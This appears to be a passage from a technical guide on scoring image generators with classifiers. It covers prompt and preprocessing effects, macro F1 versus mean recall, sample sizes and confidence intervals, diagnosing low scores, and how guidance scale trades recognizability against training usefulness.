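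Prompt wording can matter much more. Fan and colleagues tried nine ways of prompting Stable Diffusion for the same 1,000 ImageNet classes at a guidance scale of 2. The macro F1 was 0.603 when the prompt was just the class name and 0.615 when it included a dictionary description. It fell to 0.315 when the prompts were sentences written by a language model, such as "a tench with fish in the distance". Adding a background location to prompts that listed the class and its broader categories reduced the score from 0.569 to 0.381.

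The guidance scale affects the score as well, so a result such as "Stable Diffusion scores 0.6" is incomplete without the prompts and settings.

### Matching the image processing

Real and generated images usually differ in compression and size. The real ones might be compressed JPEG files of various sizes, while the generated ones are uncompressed squares. If the classifier is sensitive to these differences, the score will partly reflect them instead of class information. The usual solution is to crop, resize and compress both sets in the same way.

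*ML-based approach to classification and generation of structured light propagation* (2026) applies the same shrinking, cropping and brightness scaling to generated pictures of laser beams as to real ones when adding them to a training set. The stated reason is that any change in accuracy should then come from the generated data and not from mismatched processing.

Brightness scaling is easy to get wrong. Before an image enters a classifier, software subtracts a fixed average from each color channel and divides by a fixed spread. Khan and colleagues used two sets of ready-made CIFAR-10 classifiers that require different spreads, 0.202 and 0.247 for the red channel. Using the wrong value would change the contrast by about 22%. A sharp drop in accuracy on real images can reveal this mistake, which is another reason to measure that baseline first.

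Processing the generated and real images identically can't remove differences that arose earlier. Khan and colleagues generated images at 512×512 pixels and shrank them to 32×32 with Lanczos resampling, which keeps edges fairly sharp. The CIFAR-10 photographs had been reduced to that size years before by some other process. Khan and colleagues think the shrinking contributed to the measurable difference between the two sets. It may also explain some of the classifiers' lost accuracy. An evaluator could check this by shrinking large real photographs of the same classes in the same way and scoring them too.

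Shape can cause similar trouble. Ivanova, Göksu and Pugeault (2026), in *Multimodal Taxonomic Conditioning for Generative Plankton Imagery*, generated square pictures of plankton, tiny drifting organisms that are often long and thin. To compare the generated images with real ones, they cropped each generated picture to the organism and resized both sets the same way. But the square format had already squashed the organisms, so the generated images had an average aspect ratio of 1.19, compared with 1.40 for the real ones.

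### Fan and colleagues' protocol

Fan and colleagues' "recognizability" score is a good model for a test with many classes. They followed the same steps for each combination of generator, prompts and guidance scale:

1. Generate 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or 50,000 in all.
2. Label them with a ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer that is 86.2% accurate on real ImageNet images.
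3. Compute F1 separately for each class.
4. Average the 1,000 results with equal weight, giving the macro F1.

They chose F1 because it combines recall and precision. Recall measures how many of the images requested as a tench are classified as one, and precision falls when images requested as other classes are mistaken for a tench.

Fan and colleagues use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round from the definitions given earlier, which treat the requested label as the right answer. This doesn't affect their results, because swapping the two leaves F1 unchanged.

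The 86.2% is useful background, but it is an accuracy, and the score on generated images is a macro F1. The closest baseline would be the same classifier's macro F1 on held-out real images, with equal numbers in each class. *GenSyn10* reports both macro F1 scores for Swin-Base, 98.83% on the real photographs and 96.83% on the generated images, with 1,000 images per class in each test set.

### Accuracy, macro F1 or mean recall

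Besides accuracy and macro F1, the third common metric is mean recall, also called balanced accuracy or macro recall. It is the average of the recall scores across classes.

Suppose an evaluator generates 100 images each of classes A, B and C. The classifier labels 10 of the A images as B and 30 of the B images as A, and gets everything else right. Class A then has 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 30 false positives, so

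$$F1_A = \frac{2 \times 90}{2 \times 90 + 10 + 30} = 0.818.$$

The same calculation gives an F1 of 0.778 for B and 1 for C, so the macro F1 is 0.865. Accuracy is 260 out of 300, or 0.867.

Suppose the evaluator generates 1,000 images of B instead of 100, with the same error rates. The classifier labels 700 of them correctly and 300 as A. Class A still has 90 true positives but now has 300 false positives, so its precision falls from 75% to 23% and its F1 to 0.367. The F1 for B rises slightly, to 0.819.

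| Measure | 100 images of each class | 1,000 images of B, 100 of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.867 | 0.742 |
| Macro F1 | 0.865 | 0.729 |
| Mean recall | 0.867 | 0.867 |

Unlike in most classification problems, the evaluator chooses how many images of each class to test. This choice can raise or lower macro F1 even when the generator and classifier stay the same. Macro F1 gives each class equal weight in the final average, but each class's precision still depends on how many images there are of the other classes.

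Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, compares eight common measures, including both formulas for macro F1, and finds that only mean recall is unaffected by the proportions of the classes. Mean recall is the probability that the classifier correctly labels a random image from a randomly chosen class. A classifier that ignores the images scores $1/K$ on average over $K$ classes, however it guesses. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which concerns language models used as judges, also recommends mean recall and warns that when one class is rare, a few errors on the common class can change macro F1 drastically.

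If the classes have unequal numbers of images, an evaluator can correct for this by scaling each row of the confusion matrix to the same total. In the second example, dividing B's row by ten turns 700 and 300 into 70 and 30, which restores the macro F1 of 0.865. The correction also makes accuracy equal to mean recall.

Some tests deliberately use unequal numbers of images per class. In *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility* (2025), researchers generated medical images in the same class proportions as the real datasets, then scored them with classifiers trained on real images. This makes sense if the generated set is meant to stand in for the real one, and accuracy then measures the share of that set that matches its labels. But a macro F1 from such a test isn't comparable with Fan and colleagues' scores, which come from equal numbers of images per class.

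If each class has the same number of images, any of the three measures is reasonable as the main result. Mean recall is the safest for comparing tests with different class mixes. F1 is more useful for individual classes. In the first example, class A has a recall of 90% but an F1 of only 0.818, a sign that the classifier is also labelling images from other classes as A.

The choice of measure can change which system ranks first. Opitz re-scored the entries in a competition to classify the sentiment of tweets and found that the system with the highest accuracy had officially finished fifth, because the organizers ranked by mean recall. Of the 42 papers he examined describing language-processing competitions, only 23.8% gave a formula for their measure. Since two different formulas share the name "macro F1", evaluators should state which one they used.

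### How many images to generate

The number of images determines how much the score could vary by luck. If $p$ is the share of correct labels among $n$ independent images, an approximate 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, 50 images determine one class's recall only to within about 11 points either way.

| Images in the class | Margin at 80% | Margin at 95% |
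|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | ±6.0 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±4.3 |
| 250 | ±5.0 | ±2.7 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | ±1.4 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Fifty images per class is plenty for estimating the average accuracy over many classes. Fan and colleagues used 50,000 images in total, which gives a margin of about 0.35 percentage points for an overall accuracy of 80%.

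It is easy to read too much into the scores of individual classes. If a generator's images were recognizable exactly 80% of the time in all 1,000 classes, and we tested 50 images per class, we would expect about one class to score 60% or lower and about one to score 96% or higher by chance. The lowest-scoring class would look weak even though all the classes were equally good. A sensible approach is to start with 50 images per class, then generate a new and larger batch for any class that looks unusually weak.

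The simple formula fails near 0% and 100%. If the classifier labels all 50 images correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson score interval, a standard alternative, gives a range of 92.9% to 100% for the same result. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and for recall on scans with and without a blood clot in the lungs. In Lin and colleagues' test, where 833 of 1,000 melanomas were recognized, the Wilson interval is 80.9% to 85.5%.

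Both formulas assume that the images are independent. *GenSyn10* has six images per prompt, two from each of three generators, and images from the same prompt may tend to succeed or fail together, for example because the prompt is confusing. If so, six images from one prompt provide less evidence than six from different prompts.

### Reporting the result

A full report gives the baseline and generated scores side by side, then the recall and precision for each class. It should also include the confusion matrix, or the most frequent confusions if there are 1,000 classes. An average can hide large differences between classes. In the reverse test, for example, Ivanova and colleagues' generated plankton images gave a macro F1 of 0.664 over 144 classes, but the score was 0.765 for common classes and 0.486 for rare ones.

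The score also needs a confidence interval. F1 has no simple interval formula like the one above, so evaluators usually use the bootstrap. They draw a sample of the same size from the scored images, with repeats allowed, and recalculate F1. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

If images come in groups, the evaluator should draw whole groups. Li and Oluwadare drew patients, kept all of each patient's slices, and repeated this 5,000 times. For ResNet-50, the advantage from sharing patients was 4.3 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 6.7. An evaluator can likewise draw prompts and keep all of each prompt's images.

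This interval covers only one trained classifier. Training starts from random numbers, so a second classifier trained on the same images will make somewhat different mistakes. In Li and Oluwadare's original runs, a network called DenseNet121 beat ResNet-50 when each patient's images were kept together, but ResNet-50 did better when they were divided between the training and test sets. The researchers repeated the experiment with new random divisions and, separately, with new training seeds. Sharing patients between the sets still improved the results, but it no longer changed which network ranked higher.

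Ivanova and colleagues trained each classifier three times and reported the average and standard deviation. With real training images, the standard deviation was 0.002 for the common classes and 0.014 for the rare ones, so a single run would have been much less reliable for the rare classes. The chest CT researchers trained ten classifiers for each condition and averaged their probabilities before scoring. This gives a steadier result, but evaluators who do it should also report each classifier's score, because the combined score doesn't show how much the classifiers differ.

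Generators vary too. If the question is about one finished model, generating more images with new seeds is enough. If the question is whether a training method produces good generators, the evaluator has to train several. Suppose there are $G$ generators and $K$ classifiers, and every classifier scores the same $n$ images from each generator. If the sources of variation simply add up, the standard error of the average score is roughly

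$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_G^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_K^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Gn}},$$

where $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_K$ are the standard deviations between generators and between classifiers.

Suppose accuracy is 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points across generators and 1 point across classifiers. With one generator, one classifier and 10,000 images, the standard error is about 2.3 points. Image sampling alone contributes only 0.4 points, so generating another 90,000 images would barely help. Using five generators and five classifiers would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

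## What a low score can mean

When a score is well below the baseline for real images, by more than chance can explain, the generator may have drawn the wrong objects or mixed up similar classes. It may also have drawn the right objects in a style or texture absent from the classifier's training data. Or the generator and classifier may associate the same class name with different things. Checking the confusion matrix and the mislabelled images usually narrows down the cause.

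| Explanation | Confusion matrix | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | A few bad rows, with errors in one column or scattered | Something else, or nothing coherent |
| Similar classes mixed up | Errors between related classes, often in both directions | Could pass for either class |
| Unfamiliar style or texture | Errors in many rows, sometimes collecting in a few columns | Right object, unusual look |
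| Name with two meanings | Most of one row in a single unrelated column, or a split row | A good picture of the other meaning |

*Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) similarly distinguishes "semantic errors", where the image shows a totally different object, from "visual domain shift", where the object is right but the style is distinctly different. Either can lower the score, but only a semantic error is a failure to draw the class.

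### Wrong objects and similar classes

Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, generated images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion 1.5, now an old model. A classifier trained on ImageNet photographs scored 80.8% on real images and 68.5% on the generated ones. Among the failures, most of the "hammers" did not resemble any coherent object, while the "nails" were recognizable screws, nuts and bolts. ImageNet has a "screw" class, so the classifier probably labeled many of the failed nails as screws, but no other class was an obvious match for the hammers.

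Stable Diffusion 1.5 processes its prompts with part of CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. To find the source of the errors, Marwood and colleagues had CLIP match images to the prompts for all 1,000 classes. CLIP matched 70.1% of real photographs to the right prompt, but only 14% of those of hammers. For nails, it correctly matched 58% of the real photographs and 84% of the generated images. This suggests that CLIP represented "nail" wrongly and that the rest of the generator produced images consistent with that representation.

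A score can be low because the generator learned little about what a class name means. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate microscope images of blood cells, including basophils and eosinophils, two types of white blood cell. The generated images looked very different from real cells. The researchers think these names gave the model little more information than "Class A" and "Class B" would have.

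Confusion between similar classes is harder to attribute to the generator. If a classifier labels 15% of real alligator images as crocodiles, the same error rate on generated alligator images is no sign of a problem with those images. The evaluator should therefore compare the confusion matrices for real and generated images cell by cell.

Some classes are impossible to separate. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found a handful of essentially duplicate pairs, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". It also points out that many photographs show several prominent objects but have only one label. Similarly, if a generated picture of a hammer also shows some nails, "nail" is a reasonable answer but counts as an error.

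### Class names with two meanings

ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the construction machine and one for the wading bird. Suppose an evaluator uses the prompt "crane" for both, and the generator draws the bird 90% of the time and the machine 10% of the time. A perfect classifier would score 90% on the bird class and 10% on the machine class. The average over the two classes is 50% whatever the proportion of birds to machines, even if every picture is excellent.

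A classifier that works from class names can also fail when a name is ambiguous. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) tested a classifier that compares each image with a text for every class. When the texts were just the class names, it recognized 46% of the crane birds and none of the crane machines. With fuller descriptions, it recognized 78% of the birds and 76% of the machines.

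Many ImageNet class names are ambiguous. Marwood and colleagues asked for a "drake", which in ImageNet is a duck, and got pictures of the performer Drake. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) reports wrong images for "wing" and for "papillon", a dog breed whose name is French for "butterfly". Some of its "walking sticks" were wooden, although the ImageNet class is an insect. A generator may also lose points for a correct picture of a whiskey jug if it doesn't look like ImageNet's "whiskey jugs", which are clay jars with distinctive labels.

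To measure the effect of ambiguous prompts, Marwood and colleagues manually reviewed the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy and clarified the prompts for 105 of them, where ambiguity alone seemed to explain the errors. The overall score rose from 68.5% to 72.2%. This closed about 30% of the gap between generated and real images, so most of the gap had other causes. Because only those 105 classes changed, their average accuracy must have risen by about 35 points.

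*Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023) automates the correction. A language model suggests possible meanings for a class name, and a program picks the one that best matches images of the class. The prompt for the bird then includes "a large long-legged bird". Evaluators who clarify prompts after seeing the scores should report the results from before and after the change, as Marwood and colleagues did.

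### Missing information or an unprepared classifier

Shmelkov and colleagues showed how far a score can fall while the images still carry class information. They added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, to the CIFAR-10 training photographs and then treated the damaged photographs as if a generator had produced them.

A classifier trained on the clean photographs scored 82% on photographs with 1% of their pixels replaced by noise, and 15% on those with 20% replaced. Chance is 10%. When a classifier was instead trained on the noisy photographs and tested on clean ones, the noise barely affected accuracy.

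The noise was random, so the second classifier couldn't have learned anything about the classes from it. It must have learned from what remained of the pictures, and even at the highest noise level about 820 of the 1,024 pixels were intact. Although the first classifier had trained on clean copies of the same photographs, it failed because it had never learned to ignore stray black and white dots. Its 15% accuracy would guarantee only about 0.02 bits of class information by Fano's formula.

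The noise may still have removed some information from each picture, since a classifier can make up for damage to individual images by learning from thousands of them. Shmelkov and colleagues interpret a score far below the baseline as a sign of poor image quality. That fits the noisy photographs, but they still showed the ten classes.

### Differences that have nothing to do with class

Generators leave traces that classifiers can detect, though these aren't usually scattered black and white dots. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to identify each image's source, regardless of what the image showed. The ImageNet experiment used 100,000 training images and 50,000 test images from each source. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

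| Sources compared | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batches from the same generator (U-ViT) | 50.83% | 50.57% | 50.18% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs and EDM images | 96.25% | 89.38% | 98.43% |
| ImageNet photographs and U-ViT-H/2 images | 99.95% | 98.06% | 99.89% |
| U-ViT-H/2 images and DiT-XL/2 images | 99.66% | 86.13% | 97.59% |

The first row is a control in which the networks could not separate two batches from the same generator, so the method doesn't find differences where there are none. The last row compares two diffusion models that both generate ImageNet classes. You et al. could tell the two models' images apart too, so the traces can't all come from something peculiar to photographs, such as the way cameras compress them.

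Newer generators also leave traces in their images. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) tried to match the content of the real and generated images. They had a vision-language model describe each of 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of bear and four kinds of big cat, then used the descriptions as prompts. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set, and HunyuanImage 3.0 recreated 1,000 images. A classifier built on a network that had not been trained on ImageNet separated real from generated images with "almost perfect accuracy".

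Some of these differences come from the last step of generation. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed real photographs and rebuilt them with the component that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. A classifier trained on the rebuilt photographs had an accuracy of 70.5% on untouched ones, compared with 73.0% for a classifier trained on the originals. When they filtered the images to leave only fine detail, the accuracies were further apart, at 37.6% and 51.6%. The content of the photographs was the same, so the processing must have altered their fine texture.

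These traces can exist alongside class features that classifiers recognize. Wang and colleagues trained a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from images generated by EDM, a diffusion model trained on the same dataset. The network was over 98% accurate. In separate experiments on larger images, networks given only small patches were over 90% accurate. But when the researchers extracted features from both CIFAR-10 sets with an ordinary classifier, trained only on the photographs, the features of the real and generated images overlapped heavily.

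The evidence for that overlap is a two-dimensional plot, which can hide differences in the original features. For numerical evidence, Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks on generated images alone and measured their errors on new generated images and on real ones. For each generator, networks that made fewer errors on generated images also tended to make fewer on real ones. The correlation was strongest for Qwen-Image, with an $r^2$ of 0.92, so one error rate accounted for 92% of the variation in the other.

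As a deliberate exception, they also trained a network on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error rate was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Normal training would almost never produce such a network, but this one shows that the traces are clear enough for a classifier to treat the two kinds of image in opposite ways.

### Training a second classifier

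The check described earlier can also help explain a low score. It trains a second classifier on some of the generated images and tests it on the rest, and that classifier's accuracy is the synthetic-to-synthetic score. Images from the same prompt should all go in either the training set or the test set, like scans from the same patient.

| Real-to-synthetic score | Synthetic-to-synthetic score | Likely explanations |
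|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Different style or texture, or a consistent change of label |
| Low | Low | Missing class information, too few training images, or too weak a classifier |

Marwood and colleagues ran both tests on four sets of images. Each second classifier trained on about 1,200 generated images per class.

| Generated images | Real-to-synthetic | Synthetic-to-synthetic |
|---|---|---|
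| Original prompts, guidance scale 7.5 | 68.5% | 98.5% |
| 105 prompts clarified, guidance scale 7.5 | 72.2% | 98.8% |
| 105 prompts clarified, guidance scale 2.5 | 59.2% | 91.0% |
| Different prompt for every image | 50.9% | 81.2% |

In each case, the second classifier scored 27 to 32 points higher than the one trained on photographs. The images therefore contained a lot of class information that the first classifier had missed. Both scores fell when the guidance scale was lower or the prompts were more varied. Marwood and colleagues attribute this mainly to greater variety, which makes images harder to classify. But a lower guidance scale also makes images follow the prompt less closely, so some images may have carried less class information.

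A generator can get a high synthetic-to-synthetic score even if it draws the wrong thing. If every "drake" image shows the performer instead of a duck, a second classifier can easily learn to label him "drake". The first classifier's confusion matrix can reveal such a consistent change of label, whereas a change of style is more likely to affect many classes.

Another way to tell them apart is to run the second classifier on real photographs. If it classifies them correctly, it has learned features of the real class, as it did in the noise experiment. A failure is harder to interpret, because the generated images may show the right class but vary too little to train a classifier that works on real photographs.

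When both scores are low, the evaluator should first check the second classifier by training the same kind of network on the same number of real images. If this network also does badly on held-out real images, the problem may be the kind of network or the number of images. In one test by Shmelkov and colleagues, for example, a neural network recognized 59.4% of a GAN's CIFAR-100 images, while a random forest, a simpler kind of classifier, recognized only 19.5%.

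If the network does well on real images, the evaluator can generate more training images and see whether the synthetic-to-synthetic score keeps rising. If the score levels off at a low value, missing class information becomes the most likely explanation. Generated images can lack this information when the generator had little training data. Wang and colleagues trained EDM on 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 photographs, and people could barely recognize some of the cats and dogs it generated.

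### Low scores as evidence of concept removal

Research on concept erasure often treats a low score as success. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a common measure, the share of images in which a pretrained classifier still detects the erased concept. Lower values are better, although the measure is confusingly named the "Erasure Success Rate". *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) generates 200 images of an erased object and states that lower accuracy "indicates more successful removal". It also generates another 200 using synonyms, such as "jet" for "airplane". *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses a detector on 100 images per concept.

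*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) describes its classifier test more cautiously, as a check on whether erased concepts "remain recognizable in generated images". A low score supports the conclusion that they don't, for the prompts and classifier used. It doesn't show that the model can no longer draw the concept. Sampling also leaves a margin of error. If a detector finds the concept in none of 100 images, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate still extends to 3.7%.

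The classifier may also be wrong about what the images show. Altering a generator to remove a concept can change the look of its images, and a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may then miss an object that a person would see. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, tested this with three erasure methods and four objects. It compared the labels of three automatic classifiers with human labels on 50 images for each combination of method and object. All three classifiers did well on images from the original Stable Diffusion model but substantially worse on images from the altered models.

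Looking at the images can reveal objects the classifier missed, but not what the model would draw under other conditions. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that concepts seemingly removed from image generators have been recovered.

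## What a high score does not show: variety and usefulness for training

Suppose a generator has learned one perfect picture for each class and can draw nothing else. Asked for 1,000 frogs, it produces the same frog 1,000 times. A good classifier recognizes that frog every time, so the real-to-synthetic score is close to 100%. Shmelkov and colleagues acknowledge that in their own version of the test, a model that memorized a single training image would score very well. But a classifier trained on the 1,000 identical pictures would have only one frog to learn from and would probably miss most real frogs.

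The score can't detect this problem because class information and variety are separate quantities. The total entropy of the images splits into two parts:

$$H(X) = I(X;Y) + H(X|Y).$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the information the images carry about the label, and $H(X|Y)$ is the variety that remains among images with the same label. With ten equally likely classes, the generator that makes only one picture per class has the maximum 3.32 bits of class information and zero bits of variety. A high score sets a lower bound on $I(X;Y)$ but does not constrain $H(X|Y)$.

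Useful training images must be both recognizable and varied. The synthetic-to-real score drops if either quality is missing, so a generator with a high real-to-synthetic score and a low synthetic-to-real score may be producing recognizable images that are too much alike.

### GANs with recognizable but similar images

Shmelkov and colleagues measured both scores for five generators on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training photographs each. Four were GANs, and the fifth, PixelCNN++, builds an image one pixel at a time. A classifier trained on the real photographs was 69.4% accurate on real test photographs.

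| Generator | Real-to-synthetic | Synthetic-to-real |
|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | 59.4% | 45.0% |
| WGAN-GP, larger version | 40.4% | 26.7% |
| PixelCNN++ | 27.5% | 4.8% |
| WGAN-GP, smaller version | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| DCGAN | 2.4% | 3.5% |

The classifier trained on photographs recognized more than a quarter of PixelCNN++'s images, but a classifier trained on those images could label only 4.8% of real photographs. Images from the smaller WGAN-GP were slightly better training data, even though they were almost unrecognizable. Shmelkov and colleagues conclude that PixelCNN++ can generate acceptable images but that they lack variety. Low variety may not be the whole explanation, since the first classifier's predictions did not match the labels of nearly three-quarters of the PixelCNN++ images.

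A second experiment isolated variety by using real photographs in place of a generator's output. Shmelkov and colleagues added faint noise to the CIFAR-10 training photographs, then compared the full set of 50,000 with a random 5,000. The real-to-synthetic score was 95% for both sets, but the synthetic-to-real score fell from 91% for the full set to 80% for the smaller one. The photographs in the smaller set were just as recognizable, and the only change was that there were fewer different ones.

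This suggests a way to express a generator's variety as a number of photographs. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on SNGAN's images reached 82.2% accuracy on real ones, while classifiers trained on 5,000 and 10,000 real photographs reached 80.9% and 85.8%. SNGAN's images were therefore as useful for training as somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 photographs, although SNGAN had learned from 50,000. Accuracy leveled off at around 15,000 to 20,000 generated images for SNGAN and at about 5,000 for DCGAN, a weaker model.

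Ravuri and Vinyals controlled variety directly by adjusting a setting called truncation in BigGAN-deep, a GAN trained on ImageNet. Truncation redraws any of the generator's random starting numbers that are too far from the average. A stricter limit gives cleaner but less varied images. The researchers measured the synthetic-to-real score at each setting.

| Truncation limit | Inception score | Synthetic-to-real accuracy |
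|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 49.5 | 41.0% |
| 1.5 | 109.4 | 42.7% |
| 1.0 | 214.6 | 39.1% |
| 0.5 | 316.3 | 15.7% |
| 0.2 | 339.1 | 5.1% |
| Real photographs | 331.8 | 73.1% |

At the strictest limit, the images had a higher Inception score than real photographs but were nearly useless for training. Images that are easy to classify tend to get higher Inception scores, as they do with the real-to-synthetic score. The average also doesn't show complete failures on individual classes. Even at the best setting, the classifier trained on the generated images recognized none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

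### How guidance raises the score and reduces variety

In diffusion models, the guidance scale has a similar effect to truncation. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt $y$ and once without it ($\varnothing$). It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions by a factor $w$, the guidance scale:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x,y) - \epsilon(x,\varnothing)\big].$$

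At $w = 1$, this is just the ordinary prediction with the prompt. At higher values, the finished images follow roughly this distribution:

$$p_w(x|y) \propto p_\theta(x|y)\;p_\theta(y|x)^{\,w-1}.$$

The last factor is the probability of the label given the image, as implied by the generator itself, raised to a power. Suppose a generator without guidance would produce two pictures of a tench equally often, but the implied probability of the label "tench" is 90% for one picture and 45% for the other, perhaps because weeds hide half the fish. At a guidance scale of 2, the clear picture becomes twice as likely as the obscured one. At 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, it becomes about 90 times as likely.

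Raising the guidance scale is therefore a little like discarding every image that is hard to classify. It should raise the real-to-synthetic score, but the images it removes are often the ones that would help a new classifier learn to handle hard cases.

Fan and colleagues measured the size of this trade-off. They tried 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance scale, made 1.3 million images with each, and trained a vision transformer on every set. They then tested the new classifiers on real ImageNet photographs. Their measure of variety is the spread of each class's images in the feature space of a pretrained classifier, averaged over the 1,000 classes. These are the results for Stable Diffusion with two kinds of prompt, class names alone and class names followed by captions of real ImageNet photographs:

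| Guidance scale | Macro F1, names | Variety, names | Accuracy on real photographs, names | Macro F1, captions | Accuracy on real photographs, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.499 | 0.778 | 48.1% | 0.484 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 0.603 | 0.718 | 47.8% | 0.573 | 55.0% |
| 3 | 0.697 | 0.644 | 44.9% | 0.655 | 54.1% |
| 4 | 0.734 | 0.602 | 41.6% | 0.690 | 51.1% |
| 6 | 0.770 | 0.559 | 33.6% | 0.717 | 47.0% |
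| 7.5 | 0.780 | 0.541 | 31.2% | 0.725 | 40.4% |
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.524 | 26.1% | 0.730 | 33.6% |

As the scale increased, images generated with class names became steadily more recognizable but less useful for training. The setting with the highest macro F1 produced the worst training data of any that Fan and colleagues list. Raising the scale from 1.5 to 3 increased F1 by 0.20 and lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while raising it from 4 to 10 increased F1 by only 0.05 and lowered accuracy by 15 points.

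The prompts matter for the same reason. At a guidance scale of 2, replacing class names with captions lowered F1 from 0.603 to 0.573 but raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.0%. A caption such as "a man holding a fish" adds people, poses and backgrounds that the word "tench" alone rarely produces, and some of these make the fish harder to recognize. The captions also describe real ImageNet photographs, so they give the generator information about the test that an evaluator without real images wouldn't have.

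More variety isn't always better. Full-sentence prompts written by a language model gave high variety (0.850) but an F1 of only 0.315 and an accuracy of only 38.4%. With 80 template prompts such as "a photo of the large tench", raising the guidance scale from 1.25 to 2 improved both F1 (0.344 to 0.510) and accuracy (47.6% to 49.9%). Above 2, F1 kept rising while accuracy fell. The score is a reasonable guide when many images are unrecognizable, because making them clearer then helps.

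Sets of images with similar F1 and variety can still differ a lot in how useful they are for training. Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, had an F1 of 0.647 and a variety of 0.719 at its best setting, and a classifier trained on its images was 61.5% accurate. Stable Diffusion with captions and a scale of 3 had almost the same F1 and variety (0.655 and 0.705), but a classifier trained on its images was 54.1% accurate.

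### Why the relationship reverses between classes

Fan and colleagues got the opposite result when they kept the settings fixed and compared classes with one another. For each ImageNet class, they measured how quickly errors on real photographs fell as they added generated training images. They fitted a power law,

$$L \propto D^{-k},$$

where $L$ is the test loss, $D$ is the number of training images and a larger $k$ means that extra images help more. They did this for Stable Diffusion with captions and a guidance scale of 2.

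Classes with a higher F1 tended to have a larger $k$, while variety had almost no correlation with $k$. When the researchers sorted the 1,000 classes into ten groups by $k$, average F1 rose from each group to the next, but average variety rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that their measure of variety may be too noisy for single classes.

The two results are compatible. Changing the guidance scale alters the variety of images in nearly every class, so variety can be the main factor when comparing settings. At a fixed setting, classes differ greatly in whether the generator can draw them at all. Tiger cats and vine snakes, for example, were among the worst classes for both Stable Diffusion and Imagen. If a generator draws screws when prompted for nails, 1,000 more of its images will not help a classifier recognize nails, however varied the screws are.

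A low score for one class is therefore a warning about that class. But raising the guidance scale to improve that score may make images of the other classes less useful for training, without correcting what the generator gets wrong about the low-scoring class.

### Newer text-to-image models

Adamkiewicz and colleagues asked whether text-to-image models have become better sources of training data as their pictures have improved. They used thirteen models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the prompt and a guidance scale of 2. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on new images from the same generator and on real photographs. These are the results for seven of the models:

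| Source of training images | Year | Accuracy on new images from the same source | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 51.6% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 83.2% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 93.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 97.9% | 9.9% |
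| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | 73.0% |

The oldest model produced the best training data and one of the newest produced the worst. A classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures correctly labelled 97.9% of that model's other pictures, but only 9.9% of real photographs.

Missing class information can't explain this. Identifying one of 200 classes takes 7.64 bits, and by Fano's formula, an accuracy of 97.9% means that Qwen-Image's pictures carry at least 7.3 bits. The same formula gives minimums of 5.4 bits for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.7 for real photographs, though the true amounts could be closer together. Qwen-Image's classes are clearly very easy to tell apart, at least when every picture of a class comes from the same short prompt.

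The accuracies on new generated images are synthetic-to-synthetic scores. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real-to-synthetic score. Classifiers trained on real photographs labelled newer models' pictures more and more accurately, while classifiers trained on those pictures did progressively worse on real photographs. An evaluator who used only the real-to-synthetic score would have seen steady progress and missed the decline in usefulness for training.

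The decline over time was uneven, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 improved on 2.1. Some of the decline may also come from using a guidance scale of 2 for every model, which probably suits some models better than others. Fan and colleagues found that the best scale was 2 for Stable Diffusion, 1.5 for Imagen and 0.3 for Muse, another Google model.

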